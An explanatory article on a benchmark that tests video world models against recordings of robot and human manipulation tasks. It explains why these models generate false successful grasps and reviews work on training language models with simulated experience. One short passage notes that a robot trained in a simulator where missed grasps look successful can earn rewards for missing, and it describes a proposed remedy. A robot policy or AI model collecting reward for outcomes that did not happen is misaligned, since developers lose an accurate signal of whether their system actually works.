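The benchmark has 335 recordings of two kinds of robot, and of human hands, picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. It tests seven world models by giving each the first camera image and the full sequence of movements from a recording, then comparing the model's video with that recording. In the recordings in which people operated the robots, which lasted about two minutes each, around 40% of the attempts failed.

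In one case, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows it picking the fruit up. The video looks convincing, so a viewer who hadn't seen the recording of the real attempt would have little reason to doubt it.

All the models tracked the robot's arm or the human hand better than the objects it handled. In the first 30 seconds of the AgiBot G2 robot recordings, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the arm's position but 45.4 for the object's. An older model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. The movement commands largely determine where the arm goes, but the model has to predict how an object responds to being touched. The scores combine distance from the correct position with how recognisable the arm or object is, so 45.4 doesn't mean that the object was in the right place 45% of the time.

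The next table gives scores for the same robot. "Outcome" measures whether each attempt in the video ends in the right physical state, such as a closed drawer. "Position" averages the scores for the arm and the object.

| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, whole recording | Position, first 30 seconds | Position, whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
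| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

Scores fell over time because each model built on its own earlier predictions and never received another camera image, so its errors accumulated. The models had plenty of sensory training but no feedback as they predicted. A robot that predicted only a second or two ahead and then took a new camera image could correct many of these errors.

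Duan and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge the outcomes, which may be a weakness. Khose, Zhang and colleagues found that no single such model reliably recognised whether a robot in a generated video had completed its task. Duan and colleagues asked the model narrower questions, such as whether the gripper holds the green cup. When people compared pairs of videos, their preferences matched the benchmark's scores at least 88% of the time on every measure.

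### Why training on successes produces false successes

People who record robots for training mostly record successful attempts. Suppose that 95% of the training clips in which a gripper closes near a fruit end with the fruit in the air. In a new clip, the gripper is at an awkward angle that is four times as common before a miss as before a success. The angle reduces the odds of success from 19 to 1 to 19 to 4, which is a probability of about 83%. A model that shows the likelier outcome will show a successful grasp.

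If 40% of the training clips had ended in failure, the starting odds of success would have been only 3 to 2, and the same angle would have raised the probability of a miss to about 73%. A language model that completes a sentence with a plausible falsehood is making a similar guess. A video generator also can't easily abstain, because it has to show the fruit somewhere.

Duan and colleagues included failed or clumsy attempts in about 20% of their own training material so that models would learn what unsuccessful movements lead to. They didn't compare this with training on successes alone, so the explanation is plausible but untested. The five models in the table trained on this material and still often showed the wrong outcome. Some errors also need another explanation, such as a generated video that left one drawer open when the real robot had closed them all.

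False successes matter because developers use world models to train robots. A robot that practises in a simulator where missed grasps look successful can earn rewards for missing. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes a possible remedy, in which a separate network scores each short stretch of generated video for hallucination and the training program uses that score to adjust the reward.

An inaccurate world model can still be useful for comparing robot-control systems. Runway, a company that develops video models, reports in *Accelerating robot policy evaluation* that its simulator ranked eight such systems in the same order as real tests did. The comparison covered one robot arm doing tabletop tasks. Ranking systems is easier than predicting their success rates. If three systems succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time in real tests and a simulator predicts 60%, 75% and 90%, it ranks them correctly but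 overestimates each success rate by at least 20 percentage points.

### Language models trained on simulated experience

Some researchers have tried to improve language models with experience from a simulated world. In *Language Models Meet World Models* (2023), Jiannan Xiang and colleagues had a software agent do chores and explore at random in VirtualHome, the household simulator that Chakraborty and colleagues also used. Xiang's team then trained language models on written records of what happened. The models' scores rose by an average of 64% across 18 tasks, such as planning chores and keeping track of objects that had moved.

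These models gained new experience from text about simulated events, without any senses. The improvement supports the idea that ordinary text leaves out some useful physical information. But a model's ability to track a cup from one room to another is very different from recognizing whether it has ever learned a stranger's birthday.

*LLM-JEPA* (2025), by Hai Huang, Yann LeCun and Randall Balestriero, applies the JEPA method to language models. The model still learns to predict the next token, but it also learns to predict the vector for one version of some content from another version, such as the vector for a database query from a plain-English request for the same information. This improved results on tasks such as writing queries and solving school mathematics problems. The training used no images, robots or simulated world, so the gains don't show whether senses would help.

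Neither paper measured factual hallucination. To test directly whether simulated experience reduces it, researchers could train one copy of a language model on simulated experience and another on the same amount of ordinary text, then compare their wrong answers and abstentions on SimpleQA. To measure the effect of feedback separately, they could give both copies a task that begins with a false assumption and vary only whether the model sees the result of each action.
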